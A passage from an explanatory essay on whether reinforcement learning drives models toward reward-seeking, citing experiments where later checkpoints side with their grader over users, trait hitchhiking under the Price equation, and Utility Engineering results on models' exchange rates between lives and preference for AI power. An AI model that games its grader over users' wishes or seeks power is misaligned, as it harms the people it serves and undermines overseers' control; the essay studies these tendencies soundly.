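If all the rounds use one kind of task, both approaches grow by a factor of about 21,000, so the general strategy is still 10,000 times rarer than the trick. If the rounds cover 100 kinds of task equally, each trick gets only ten rounds and grows by about 10%. The general strategy gains from all 1,000 rounds and ends up almost twice as common as any single trick. The essay *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to reach a similar result, that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first.

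This would make a model more consistent across tasks, as step 3 predicts, but unlike the money pump, it doesn't require anyone to exploit the model or show it a contradiction. The winning strategy needn't be reward-seeking or greedy. "Find out what the user wants" and "avoid damage that nobody asked for" could also work in many environments if graders rewarded them.

Training can also spread traits that no grader intends to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to relate changes in a trait to reproductive success. In a simulation, a trait that tended to accompany good actions became more common, although it had no effect on the reward. A trait that tended to accompany bad actions became rarer, and one that never appeared could not spread. If the most thorough planning reports happen to mention wildlife, training for thoroughness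 could make a model mention wildlife more often. If reports that mentioned wildlife scored badly because they delayed construction, the habit would fade, even if nobody meant to discourage it.

Evidence from real models is divided on whether reinforcement learning makes them seek reward. Researchers at Apollo and OpenAI took versions of one model from different stages of training and taught each that its grader and another authority, such as its users, wanted different things. Later versions sided more with the grader. The blogger vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This result shows that reinforcement learning needn't produce reward-seekers, but it doesn't refute the general prediction, because Olmo's training may have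 differed in variety, length or some other respect.

### Animals, land and power

A coherent model could still value other species highly or not at all. In the ladder experiment, "life and species" was the most consistent of twelve categories. With reasoning, models passed an average of 89% of its sequences, against 39% for personal freedom, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed all of them. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce disagreements in the texts they learned from, and that people disagree less about living things than about religion or freedom. However, the category had only four ladders. A high score also means only that a model preferred milder harms to worse ones, or larger benefits to smaller ones, so the model might still care more about a pay rise than about any of those harms or benefits.

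The method in *Utility Engineering* could measure how much a model would give up for another species. Mazeika and colleagues used it to calculate exchange rates between goods, and found that GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They name animal species among the goods the method can compare, but the biases they discuss concern people of different nationalities and religions, particular individuals, and AI systems.

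The shape of those valuations may matter more than the exchange rates. The researchers found that the value a model placed on N units of a good often closely followed the curve a ln(N) + b, so each extra unit added less than the one before. If a model valued both its own land and wild land this way, and acted on those values, it would behave like the agent with two logarithms and leave nature a fixed share however rich it became. But the published curves cover things such as human wellbeing, so nobody can infer from them how a model would value the last hectare of a forest.

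The same study comes closest to measuring an interest in resources. The researchers scored outcomes by how much power they would give an AI system and checked whether models preferred the higher-scoring ones. Models moderately preferred outcomes that gave an AI non-coercive power, and this preference did not change with capability. With some exceptions, more capable models were more opposed to coercive power. More capable models also had much more coherent preferences. This is weak evidence against the strong reading of step 4, on which coherence itself removes restraint. It is weak because companies train chatbots to give acceptable answers, and a model that rejects coercion in a questionnaire might still use it to finish a task.

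Liking power is also different from wanting to use up everything within reach. To test for a resource maximizer, researchers could have a model divide a fixed area of simulated land between its own projects and wild habitat, then repeat the test with larger areas. The amount left wild each time would show which of the earlier utility functions the model's choices resembled. Some of those functions leave almost the same amount wild, and putting an ore deposit under the last habitat would help to tell them apart. None of the coherence experiments described here gave a model a scarce resource to divide in this way.
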